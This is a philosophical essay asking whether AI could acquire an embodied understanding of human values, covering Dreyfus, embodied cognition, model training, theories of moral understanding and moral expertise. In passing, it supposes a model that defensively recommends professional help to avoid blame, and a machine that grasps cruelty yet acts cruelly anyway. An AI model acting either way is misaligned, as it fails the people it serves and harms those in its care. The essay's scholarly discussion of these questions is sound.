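# Whether AI Systems Can Acquire an Embodied Understanding of Human Values Within the Next Century

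## The question and the skeptic's argument

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence could understand human values or only produce acceptable sentences about them. Some hold that people understand values through their bodies. On this view, a person knows what cruelty is partly because she has a body that feels pain, needs food and company, and once had to be carried and comforted by other people. Present AI systems have no such body, and skeptics who accept this view doubt that more data or faster computers can make up for the lack. The disagreement was mostly academic until large numbers of people began asking moral and personal questions of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these networks to predict text and then usually adjust them with feedback.

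Suppose a 79-year-old man on a surgical ward becomes confused and frightened at three in the morning, two days after a hip operation. He does not know where he is, has pulled out a drip, and keeps trying to climb over the bed rail. A junior nurse wonders whether to tie his wrists to the bed. She types a description of the situation into a language model and reads the same description over the telephone to a colleague with thirty years' experience on such wards.

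Both answers advise against using straps yet. They recommend first looking for a cause, such as pain, a full bladder or a new drug. They also suggest keeping the noise down, sitting where the man can see you and calling his daughter. Both warn that straps might prevent a fall, but that a man who already thinks strangers mean him harm will fight the straps. If nothing else keeps him safe, they advise using straps briefly and staying with him.

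What, if anything, does the older nurse understand here that the model does not? She has been a hospital patient. She has tied patients down, and she remembers one of them begging. If this man breaks his other hip tomorrow, she will have to think about what she said on the telephone. The model has no such experiences, though its training text includes many accounts by people who have. One answer is that the nurse's experiences are only how she gained her knowledge, and that the advice contains all of it. The skeptic's answer is that she, unlike the model, grasps why the straps would be bad for him, and that this difference will eventually affect what they advise in a case nobody has written up. Her history could also mislead her, since a painful memory of restraining a patient might make her hesitate too long over a man who is about to fall.

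### Four premises and a conclusion

The skeptic's argument runs as follows.

1. Dependence: human-like moral understanding depends on having a living, feeling, social body.
2. Lack: today's machine learning systems have no such body.
3. No substitute: text, images, robot bodies and simulated needs cannot supply what a living body supplies.
4. Time: no machine learning system will acquire such a body, or an adequate substitute for one, by 2126.

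Conclusion: AI systems will not acquire an embodied understanding of human values by 2126.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who rejects dependence can grant that machines have no living bodies and still reject the conclusion, because she thinks the nurse's memories are one route among others to the same knowledge. Someone who rejects lack thinks that some system, perhaps a robot, already has the right kind of body. Someone who rejects the no-substitute premise may agree that the body matters in people and still think it replaceable. Human life depends on working kidneys, but dialysis keeps people alive without them, and perhaps a vast written record of human pain does a similar job for a machine. Someone who rejects the time premise can accept the other three and expect engineers to grow an artificial creature with a living body in 2090.

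The no-substitute and time premises overlap less than they seem to. The no-substitute premise concerns things that engineers already use or experiment with, while the time premise also covers whatever they have not thought of yet. Refuting the argument would not prove its conclusion false. A person could think that bodies are irrelevant and still doubt that machines will understand values, for example because she thinks that no computer understands anything.

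Skeptics make three different claims that are easy to confuse. The strongest is that a machine can never have this understanding. A more cautious claim is that present methods will not produce it, though other methods might. The argument above concludes only that it will not happen by 2126. If such understanding is impossible, the other two claims follow. But the failure of present methods would not rule out success by 2126, since someone may find new methods by 2050, and failure by 2126 would not rule out success by 2300. The claims also need different evidence. Showing impossibility requires an argument about what machines are, while defending a deadline requires an estimate of how fast the field will move. If language models handled the restraint case badly in 2026, that would be evidence against present methods but would have little bearing on the other two claims.

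### From chess programs to language models

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known source of the argument, moved between these claims over some forty years. The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with an early AI project, hired him as a consultant in 1964. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), made a claim about methods, concluding that progress on much of intelligence would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. According to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020), the leaders of RAND's AI project thought the report was nonsense and opposed its publication, but it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Papert (1968) replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which made fun of the argument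 that a computer-driven arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

*What Computers Can't Do* made the body central to the skeptic's argument in 1972. In it, Dreyfus argued that recognising a tune or a spoken sentence is a bodily skill, and that having a body involves more than controlling movable arms. More directly relevant to values is his claim that bodily needs are what make some things in a situation matter and others not. He quotes Satosi Watanabe, a researcher on pattern recognition, who held that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Watanabe thought that an engineer can give a machine a goal, but that the machine has no access to the source of people's goals.

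Dreyfus agreed with the thought but disliked the word "values". It suggested to him a table of preferences that a person could inspect and swap, and he thought a concern loses its force once someone treats it that way. In the ward case, he would presumably have said that the man's terror is part of how the room looks to the nurse when she walks in, not an entry in a table opposite the risk of a fall. Dreyfus added that people often find out what they needed only when they get it. His example is a man who falls in love and now needs a particular woman he did not need before he met her.

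He was arguing against people like N. S. Sutherland, an experimental psychologist who had called hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain parochial because one could imagine intelligent systems without them. Sutherland's view has held up better so far on intelligence, since language models write software and solve hard mathematical problems without ever having been hungry. It is less clear whether his view holds for values, because human values are in good part about hunger and pain.

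Dreyfus's 1972 claim of impossibility applied only to digital computers. They pass through a series of determinate states, so he thought they could not simulate needs that stay indeterminate until something satisfies them. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, sets a similar condition, requiring a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours.

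By 2007 Dreyfus had also softened his objection to digital machines. He now followed the neuroscientist Walter Freeman in accepting that a digital computer could model the brain's jumps from one stable pattern of activity to another. But he thought it would also need a model of a body with human needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He wrote that supercomputers containing such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world", but gave no argument for this. His stated doubt is a forecast about engineering, very close to the time premise.

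Fjelland returned to the bolder claim, arguing that computers cannot reach human-like intelligence even in principle because they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world. Part of his evidence was Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that called one of his questions dumb and could not explain why. Current language models handle such exchanges easily, so the example is no longer persuasive, but the claim that computers are not in the world never rested on it alone. In *Dynamic Cognition Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa and de Oliveira have since applied Dreyfus's critique to teaching machines values. They suspect that engineers struggle to specify values because engineers treat values as representations inside a system. They would rather start from models in which brain, body and surroundings continuously shape one another.

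While Dreyfus was arguing with computer scientists, a research programme called embodied cognition grew up around related ideas. Mainstream cognitive science treated thinking as computation, in which the brain receives symbols from the senses, transforms them by rule, and produces a response. Researchers in embodied cognition thought this account left out too much of the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, they drew on J. J. Gibson's work on how moving animals perceive, on phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience), especially that of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and on neural networks, the same broad class of system as today's language models.

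An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, as one of three landmark books. The book argues that cognition depends on the kinds of experience that come from having a body that can sense and move, and that these abilities are part of a wider biological, psychological and cultural setting. Enactivism, one branch of the school that followed, draws no sharp line between living and thinking. On that view, a bacterium that keeps itself alive is already doing, in a simple form, what minds do.

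The programme's claims vary a good deal in strength. Some researchers hold only that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire. Others want to drop talk of internal representations, or to count the body as literally part of the thinking system. A skeptic about AI and values needs only the first claim, provided that moral concepts are among those the body limits. The experimental record is uneven. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Cruz (2019) expects machines with bodies to come to share human moral foundations. He concedes that several well-publicised early results did not replicate, including the reported effect of gripping a pencil in the mouth on people's feelings, but he finds good reasons for the programme elsewhere.

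The systems that skeptics were arguing about changed over the same decades. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions in ways its programmers had worked out. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 150,000 human games and then from playing against earlier versions of itself. It acquired a kind of judgement that expert players could not put into rules. Fjelland grants that this was tacit knowledge of a sort, but confined to an idealised world. Records of Go games contain nothing about pain or shame, whereas language models learn from text in which people describe both at length. A skeptic in 1972 hardly needed the no-substitute premise, since nobody was offering a substitute, but the argument against language models depends heavily on it.

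### How language models and robot models learn

Training a language model has two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, software cuts an enormous collection of text into tokens, most of them words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text is "The nurse sat down and took the old man's", and the next word is "hand". If the network gave "hand" the probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons, to make "hand" a little more likely there.

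The computers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The network gets better at prediction by learning grammar and facts. It also learns patterns in how frightened people behave and how others respond to them, because these patterns help it predict much of the text.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, kind or unkind. Post-training turns it into an adviser. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer. No such check exists in the case of the man on the ward, so the scores have to come from people who compare answers, from a second network that imitates those people's preferences, or from a model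 that applies written principles.

The principles for Anthropic's Claude models are public. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith prefer good judgement to strict rules and ask for genuine care and practical wisdom, a phrase that goes back to Aristotle's term for the trained ability to see what a situation calls for and act on it. They worry that a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, may learn more generally to protect itself from blame. Anthropic reports that it aimed to train Claude Sonnet 5.5 to behave in line with this document. If the skeptic is right, such training can produce the behaviour without the understanding.

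Robot models extend this method, and engineers commonly start with a network that already handles text and images. Software converts the robot's camera images into lists of numbers of the same form as those for words, and the network receives them along with an instruction such as "bring the blanket." It outputs a motor command, such as turning a joint by a certain amount or closing the gripper. After the robot moves, the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats. To get training data, people often steer a robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and the network then learns to predict the commands from the images. Some developers also train the network by trial and error, scoring its attempts, frequently in simulation.

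The training signal is still a prediction error or a score, and harm to the robot does not affect it unless an engineer includes that harm in the score.

### Five senses of embodiment

Whether such a robot has a body depends on what a body is. The word "embodiment" covers at least five different things.

- Casing: a physical object houses the system and marks where it ends.
- Loop: what the system does changes what it senses next, and what it senses changes what it does.
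- Need: some internal conditions, such as temperature or energy, must stay within limits or the system breaks down for good, and part of its activity goes into keeping them there.
- Social place: others raise it, rely on it, blame it and look after it, over a life with a past.
- Felt body: hunger, warmth or a strap around the wrist feels like something to it.

Engineers usually call an AI embodied if it has a physical casing and a loop between sensing and acting. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, think this misses what is special about organisms. They see no deep difference between choosing a movement in a room and choosing a word in a conversation, because in both cases the designers have decided in advance what counts as an input and an output. An organism has to keep itself going, and it can fail. A phone can flash warnings as its battery runs down, but letting the battery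 die has no consequence for the phone, which works as before once someone charges it. Decay alone doesn't make something embodied either, since even a soufflé decays. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program unable to move through space might, in the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

They set a strict standard, asking for a system that keeps renegotiating the design of its body, including what it can sense. An adult human does only a little of that. The skeptic can use a weaker standard, because a body that its owner must keep within limits or lose is enough to distinguish the nurse from the phone.

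Five cases show how the senses come apart.

| | Casing | Loop | Need | Social place | Felt body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No single one | In text | No | In part | No good evidence |
| Remotely operated robot | Yes | Only through its operator | No | The operator's | The operator's |
| Humanoid run by a language model | Yes | Yes | Barely | In part | No good evidence |
| Agent in a virtual world | No | Yes, in simulation | Simulated at most | In part | No good evidence |
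| Person with locked-in syndrome | Yes | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A chatbot runs on computers in data centres, often as many copies at once, so no single object is its casing. It does have a kind of loop, most clearly when it works as an agent that runs a command, reads the result and picks the next one. Beaulieu and Kriegman allow that a language model would have a linguistic counterpart of a physical body if it helped settle how people use words, rather than only following existing usage.

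A remotely operated robot, such as one that a bomb-disposal officer steers from a van, has arms and cameras, but only the officer connects what the cameras show to what the arms do. Dreyfus took from earlier philosophers the example of a blind man's cane, which the man stops experiencing as an object in his hand and instead uses to perceive the things it touches. The robot extends the officer's perception and reach in the same way, so any fear in the situation is the officer's.

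If a language model takes the officer's place, the loop closes without a person in it. A humanoid can drop a cup, detect this through its cameras and try again. It can also walk to a charger when its battery is low, but this only resembles hunger, because a flat battery interrupts the robot without damaging it, as with a phone. Breakage is closer to a need, though the robot's owners usually do the repairs.

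In a virtual world, a programmer can give an agent something like hunger by adding a number that falls over time and having the program delete the agent when the number reaches zero. The no-substitute premise concerns whether this is a need or only a representation of one. In a footnote, Cruz treats perceiving and thinking as if one had a body as equivalent to having one. Beaulieu and Kriegman's reasoning implies that the programmer did the important part of the work by deciding what hunger would be.

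Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. People with the condition are awake and think clearly but can move little except their eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a memoir in this state by blinking one eyelid. The loop of sensing and acting has shrunk to almost nothing, yet nobody would say that these patients have stopped understanding cruelty or kindness. Their cases show that people can keep an understanding of values with very little of this loop. But because these patients spent years moving about before the stroke, their cases leave open whether people need the loop to acquire that understanding.

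The premise that AI systems lack bodies is false of some current systems if a body means a physical casing or a loop of sensing and acting, but it is true of the systems people use if having a body means having needs. Beaulieu and Kriegman mention robots that reshape themselves to recover from injury and small machines made of living tissue, but they judge that these are mostly passive in their surroundings and do little to secure their own survival.

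It is harder to say whether AI systems have a social place. People talk to chatbots all day and give some of them jobs. But the nurse can lose her licence or the trust of the man's daughter, and either loss would hurt her. It is unclear what a model loses when a company withdraws it, and the answer seems to depend on whether the model has needs or feelings. A skeptic can also point out that neither prediction nor feedback obviously requires bodily feeling, though she has no agreed test that would rule out such feeling in an AI system.

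The argument therefore works only if "body" means the same thing in the dependence premise and the lack premise. Much of the work on embodied cognition concerns the loop of sensing and acting, such as perceiving by moving or forming concepts by handling things. If that work is the evidence for dependence, then a robot that senses and acts already has the kind of body that the evidence concerns, and the lack premise is false for it. To defend the lack premise, a skeptic needs evidence that moral understanding depends on need or feeling. That evidence is harder to get, but need and feeling are closer to what made the nurse seem different from the model.

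## What it takes to understand a value

Whether moral understanding requires need or feeling depends partly on what understanding is. People use "understanding a value" to describe four different states, and a machine might reach some of them without the others.

She may only be able to predict what people will call wrong. A historian of the Spanish Inquisition can nearly always tell which acts an inquisitor would have condemned, while thinking most of them harmless. Prediction can also fall short of moral judgement in everyday decisions. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple, Tom and Sara, who wonder whether to ask his wealthier parents to pay more towards their wedding than hers. They can know that his parents would happily pay and still not know whether it is reasonable to ask.

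Knowing that an act is wrong also requires a true moral belief and good grounds for it. The standard example comes from Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford. Eleanor enjoys meat but has noticed that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong.

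She does not yet understand the reasons well enough to judge new cases. If someone asks her about fish, or about animals that farmers keep in better conditions, she has no basis for an answer.

A person cares about a value when the wrongness of an act gives them some motive to avoid it, or some feeling against it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, whose commitment to opposing sexism and racism exceeds his understanding of them, because he recognises only the blatant cases and cannot work out how the words apply to subtler ones. A con man may understand more than he cares, since telling a widow the right lies requires him to know exactly why losing her savings would ruin her.

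### Understanding as ability or as knowledge

According to Hills, a person who understands why something is wrong must correctly judge that it is wrong and what makes it so, and must be able to do six things with that judgement. In the ward case, suppose that tying the confused man's wrists would be wrong because it would terrify him and gentler measures remain untried. The older nurse can follow a colleague's explanation of this and give one in her own words. If she hears only about the terror and the untried measures, she can conclude that the straps would be wrong, and if she hears only that they would be wrong, she can supply the reason. She can also do both in a similar but not identical case, such as that of a calm woman with dementia who keeps pulling at a feeding tube.

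Understanding in this sense is like knowing how to swim. Hills thinks people can rarely teach it just by explaining it, and that learners have to practise. She values it because it leads to true judgements in other cases and lets people do the right thing for the right reason. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to acts rightly, but in her view his action has no moral worth.

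Hills does not mention a body or feelings in describing the six abilities. Language models do several of them fluently, such as following an explanation and putting it into other words. If Hills is right, a skeptic has to show that the models fail at one of the others, most plausibly the extension to unfamiliar cases, or argue that a model makes no judgements and so has none to explain.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, denies that understanding is a separate mental state from knowledge. In a fuller version of Hills's example, the friend also tells Eleanor the reason, that modern farming is cruel. Hills thinks Eleanor still fails to grasp it. Sliwa thinks Eleanor knows much less than her friend, who has read about filthy stalls, calves taken from their mothers and terror on the way to slaughter. On this account, how much a person knows depends on which possibilities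 she can tell apart. Suppose a doctor tells two people that a mutual friend died of small cell carcinoma of the lung. The listener with medical training can rule out large cell cancer, while the other, who has never heard of either type, learns only that it was lung cancer and not a heart attack or a car crash.

Moral understanding as a general capacity is then the ability to acquire moral knowledge from the relevant evidence, by any route. Sliwa imagines Julie, who is kind and honest and does the right thing because she notices what matters, but can offer little explanation beyond "it would be unkind not to help." Julie lacks several of Hills's abilities, yet it would be odd to say she has no moral understanding. Sliwa also cites George Orwell, who watched guards lead a condemned man to the gallows in Burma. When the man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, Orwell saw what was wrong with killing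 him, without having reasoned his way to it.

Both sides of the argument about machines can use this account. On this account, people with weak emotional responses may compensate by reasoning better, and Eleanor can reach understanding through weeks of conversation with her friend, which suggests that enough reading might do the same. But Sliwa thinks that some knowledge cannot be put into words. Before "stalking" entered common usage in the early 1990s, a victim could know very well what was happening to her but be unable to convey it fully. Sliwa also finds it plausible that nobody can fully appreciate the shame of a sexual assault survivor without having had a similar experience. A skeptic could take the no-substitute premise almost directly from these remarks, although they cover only part of moral knowledge.

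Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether understanding can depend on luck. Hills imagines a school where all the history books but one are wildly inaccurate. The pupil who happens to get the accurate one reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks she understands why he was evil, even though the luck involved means she does not know why. Sliwa compares her to a woman who mistakes an apple-shaped box for an apple and is right that there is an apple in front of her only because the box contains a real one. Language models learn from text that mixes sound and unsound moral claims. For Sliwa, it matters how a model came to favour the sound ones, while for Hills it is enough that the model can now use them in the right ways.

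All of a language model's information about pain comes from other people's reports. This would disqualify it from understanding a value if nobody could respond properly to a moral reason they knew only from someone else. Jones and Schroeter argue against Hills that people can, and that denying this has bad consequences. For example, if Peter can't yet see that a man is sexist, he would do better to believe the women who tell him so than to wait until he can see it for himself.

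### Judging an act wrong without caring

Many philosophers think that moral judgements are practical, meaning that someone who makes one has at least some motivation to act on it, other things being equal (Hills 2015, *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*). This view is called motivational internalism. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from elsewhere, such as a separate desire to be good, and can be missing altogether.

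The test case is the amoralist, a person who says that stealing is wrong and explains why, but has no motivation to avoid stealing. Externalists see nothing incoherent in him. Internalists usually reply that he is not making a moral judgement. When he says "wrong" he means "what you people call wrong", which puts him in the same position as the historian of the Inquisition. The dispute became important because beliefs alone do not seem to motivate anyone, so if moral judgements do motivate people, perhaps they are not beliefs. Hills thinks this may be the most discussed argument in metaethics, but it does not convince her.

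Philosophers often cast the psychopath as the amoralist, though *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* warns that the psychopath they describe may bear little resemblance to any psychiatric patient. Ordinary people may be better evidence. *A meaty problem*, a thesis on meat-eating, discusses "conflicted carnivores", who admit that they cannot justify eating meat but eat it anyway with little or no guilt. Weakness of will is a poor explanation, since these people act on their moral views in many other matters. The thesis argues that moral motivation needs an emotional response as well as a rule, and that the response is missing where a person's belief about meat differs from her society's. An internalist can reply that a little guilt is still some motivation. The carnivores are also indifferent only about meat, so they do not show that someone could be indifferent to all of morality.

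If internalism is true, a language model with no motivation makes no moral judgements, however good its explanations are. Whether an AI system could make them then depends on what counts as motivation. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, describe values by their function, which is to rank options and guide choice. They imagine a customer who could slip an expensive book into her bag unseen. Her honesty consists in ranking theft below paying or leaving without the book, and acting accordingly. They argue that an artificial agent can contain such a ranking, and cite text-based games in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one.

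On this account, machines can be motivated fairly easily, and internalism does not prevent them from making moral judgements. Watanabe, whom Dreyfus quoted, would presumably have said that these agents have objectives but no values. To defend that reply, a skeptic has to claim that motivation requires feeling, which internalism alone does not imply.

If externalism is true, a machine could understand why the straps would be cruel and apply them anyway. Many researchers on AI risk worry about something like this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports such a separation. She argues that people's intelligence is bound up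 with their goals, values and particular social setting, and she expects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its own upbringing. But her evidence comes from humans, and it does not show that intelligence and goals must be linked in a machine. Post-training already changes much of what a model will do while leaving most of its knowledge in place, which is some evidence against her view.

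### Knowing what pain is like

The skeptic might answer that a machine could not understand why the straps are cruel, because it does not know what fear or pain is like. A thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, published in 1982, helps to test this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes its subject, Mary, as a brilliant scientist confined to a black-and-white room with a black-and-white monitor. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, which is what it is like to see red.

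Suppose that Mary sees colours normally but has never felt pain. She knows all about nerves and brains, and she has read what torture victims have written. Then she burns her hand. Kahane (2010) argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* that such a person gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what there is reason to do. If so, she may also learn something about why burning other people is wrong.

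A critic can reply that Mary already had the reason, because she knew that people scream and beg when someone burns them and will do almost anything to make it stop. On this view, the burn either makes what she knew vivid, much as a photograph of a famine may move a man who knew the death toll, or gives her new abilities. On David Lewis's account, which Sliwa applies to injustice and poverty, a person who tastes Vegemite for the first time becomes able to remember, imagine and recognise the taste. Neither the vividness nor the abilities look like a further moral reason.

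The point about vividness is persuasive for Mary because she knows every physical fact, and so could in principle work out how anyone would react to any injury. A real doctor who had never felt pain would know far less. When a patient described an unusual sensation, the doctor would have to look up what other patients had said about it, and might find nothing. Language models are more like this doctor than like Mary.

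Two objections weaken the appeal to ability. On Hills's account, understanding consists of abilities, so if the burn helps Mary imagine how an untried treatment would feel, and so judge new cases better, it has added to her understanding. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that even if everything Mary gains is an ability, her new knowledge may still include a fact. Neither objection shows that the ability can only come from pain. Some other process might produce equally good judgements about how things feel.

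Whether Mary lacked a reason also depends on what makes pain bad. Many people hold that a pain nobody dislikes is not bad in itself, and some infer that pain is bad only because we dislike it. If they are right, Mary could learn most of what she needs to know from disliking grief or nausea. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, rejects the inference and argues that pain can be bad because of how it feels. If so, her textbooks left out what makes burning people cruel. A machine with no feelings would be worse off than Mary on either theory, since it would never have disliked anything.

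A related dispute concerns what people who have suffered a wrong understand about it. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, argues that it would be a mistake to replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony with a historian's account, because survivors understand what it means to live as someone to whom this happened, and causing such pain is part of the evil. Lidal Dror, whom Vanello criticises, argues that oppression is wrong mostly because of objective features, such as unequal treatment, which outsiders can study. Dror worries that if outsiders could not know these things, they would have an excuse for their ignorance. Vanello shares the worry and does not claim that victims are better placed overall.

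Experience seems to give people some, but not all, of their understanding of how bad cruelty is. People understand why murder is wrong without having been murdered. Knowing what pain is like also doesn't guarantee that someone will care about another person's pain. Torturers rely on that knowledge, although some philosophers maintain that a torturer who really took in his victim's suffering could not be indifferent to it.

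### Sensitivity without human feelings

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks engineers can set most of this aside. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he asks how artificial systems might become sensitive to ethical concerns. He defines this sensitivity, roughly, as a robust and reliable capacity to detect the ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes and to respond to them appropriately. A system in the ward would have to detect that the man is frightened, that he might fall and that his daughter could calm him, and give each fact its proper weight.

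People often understand another person's state of mind through empathy, but Railton thinks a machine could model it from the person's behaviour without reliving it. The machine would also have to give weight to that person's goals for their own sake when it compares possible actions. This is a form of caring in the thin sense that Swoboda and Lauwaert use, so Railton requires more than prediction. He also describes affect as the brain's capacity to combine many kinds of information and redirect attention, memory and motivation together, and he suggests that engineers might copy this function.

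Railton draws a comparison with translation. François Villon's line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" has a famous English version, "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" Railton argues that even without feeling nostalgia, an intelligent system could represent enough of the line's meaning, and of English usage, to choose this version over the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?"

Current language models can produce the better translation, but they have had plenty of chances to read it. Dante Gabriel Rossetti coined "yesteryear" for this line in the nineteenth century because no existing word had the right feel, and a skeptic may doubt that a system without nostalgia would have seen the need. This is a high bar, since most readers who love the line could not have coined the word either. A more serious problem is that translation tests only half of Railton's definition, since an interpreter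 can translate a patient's plea for help perfectly and do nothing about it.

Railton also compares artificial agents to corporations, governments, universities and trade unions. These organizations have no unified consciousness or feelings, yet they pursue goals, hold themselves to norms and make commitments they can keep or break. People have learned to deal with them through contracts, laws and rival institutions, though he admits that this work is unfinished. He expects people could negotiate terms of cooperation with artificial agents in a similar way.

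One objection to this comparison is that corporations act through people who have feelings. A hospital may require a senior nurse to review any use of straps on patients every hour, and the rule may protect patients even when nobody on duty feels much pity. But somebody wrote the rule because she knew what straps do to people, and somebody has to notice when following it would be cruel. Without people, the hospital has no way to detect anything. Corporations are also a discouraging model of ethical sensitivity, given how much law and inspection it takes to keep them honest. The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that people can live under shared rules with an agent that has no feelings of its own, but it does not show that such an agent understands the rules.

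### The same abilities or the same inner basis

Of the states discussed here, the skeptic's argument requires understanding why, together with caring. She has to mean a grasp of moral reasons that carries over to cases nobody has written up and that motivates whoever has it. Prediction is too weak, because language models already predict many moral verdicts. If she defined understanding to include knowing what pain is like, the dependence premise would be true by definition, and evidence about unusual people or new machines could not count for or against it. She does better to claim that feeling produces this grasp and this concern, which could turn out to be false.

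Calling a machine's understanding "comparable" to a human's can similarly mean two things. It can mean that the machine has the same abilities, so that it judges unfamiliar cases as well as the older nurse does and acts on its judgement. Or it can mean that those abilities have the same inner basis, something like her fear, her pity and her memory of the patient who begged. People seldom meet a good nurse who feels nothing, so they rarely separate the two meanings in everyday talk.

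The phrase "embodied understanding" in the skeptic's conclusion suggests the inner basis, but the practical worry about the advice on the junior nurse's screen concerns the abilities. A machine without feelings that consistently advised as well as her colleague would resolve that worry, though the question of inner basis would remain open. Proof that the machine lacks the inner basis would give the nurse no reason to distrust its advice, unless the lack causes it to give bad advice about some patient.

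## Whether moral judgement can be learned from examples

According to one long-standing skeptical argument, a machine would lack the older nurse's abilities as well as their inner basis. On this view, good moral judgement is practical wisdom, which nobody can write down as a set of rules. People acquire it by sharing their lives with others and seeing how their own actions turn out. A system that has only processed records of what people said and did will therefore lack it, and its advice will eventually go wrong.

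### From rules to intuition

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart based their version on how people become good at driving and chess. *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes five stages. A novice driver follows a rule based on something anyone can measure, such as "change gear at ten miles an hour". An advanced beginner follows looser maxims based on things she has learned to recognise, such as "change up when the engine sounds as if it is racing". A competent driver picks a goal and works out how to reach it, and the result leaves her relieved or shaken. A proficient driver senses at once that she is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to decide whether to brake, whereas an expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

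As evidence for the last stage, they had the international master Julio Kaplan play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard as beeps, about one a second. The sums left him little attention for working out moves, but he more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker master.

If ethical conduct is a skill of this kind, it should develop in the same way. Their example is a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where the child's friend is, the child tells him, and the friend dies. Regret and guilt teach the child that the rule needs an exception, perhaps for cases where the truth would get someone seriously hurt. That maxim also fails in some situations. With enough experience, the child grows into an adult who tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting the rule or the maxim. This requires a learner to see the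 same similarities between situations that experts see. The learner must also feel satisfaction or regret at the right outcomes, just as a driver must not feel elated by a skid if he is to become a good driver.

Experts also find it hard to explain what they know. Fjelland cites the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who worked out how sharply a cyclist must turn the handlebars at a given speed to stay upright. Cyclists do not know the formula, and it would not help them. When experts try to spell out what they do, they usually fall back to a lower stage. For this reason, the Dreyfus brothers expected little from expert systems, programs that engineers wrote to reproduce specialists' decisions.

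The comparison with chess is weakest on what counts as success. A chess player wins or loses, but in ethics, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus admit, the only measure is the conduct and approval of people already accepted as ethical experts. They think this circularity is harmless. But it weakens any complaint from them that a machine merely learns what people approve of, since on their account human learners do the same. It also seems to imply that a man who has mastered the customs of a slave-owning town is an ethical expert, at least by that town's standards.

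DeSouza (2012) argues that Dreyfus's account has a different gap, because it neglects the ethical know-how that people develop before they start to reflect, on which all later expertise depends. A two-year-old who brings her crying brother a toy, for example, is not applying a rule. If DeSouza is right, children learn rules such as "never lie" rather late in their ethical education, after much of the important learning has happened.

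### Judgement that no code captures

In the classic statement of the claim about rules, John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would strike people as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are part of moral judgement at all.

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this to argue that autonomous weapons will never exercise moral judgement. In their view, a weapon could do so only if engineers could reduce moral judgement to a list of principles, which is impossible. They rely on Dreyfus for the claim that computers have to work from explicit instructions. They leave open whether moral judgement instead requires consciousness, practical wisdom or a capacity to adjust principles and intuitions to one another. They accept that they may be mistaken, but if they are right,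 no future machine of any kind will exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his colleagues have another argument, which would hold even if someone discovered a perfect moral code. A soldier ought to act for the right reasons, and they think a machine acts for no reasons because it has no beliefs about what counts in favour of an action. They compare it to a sociopath who fights within the laws of war but is never moved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such men, even one that never shot a civilian. Their unease would be about why the soldiers act as they do, not how well they behave. Purves and his colleagues still accept that an autonomous weapon might be the better choice if it made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

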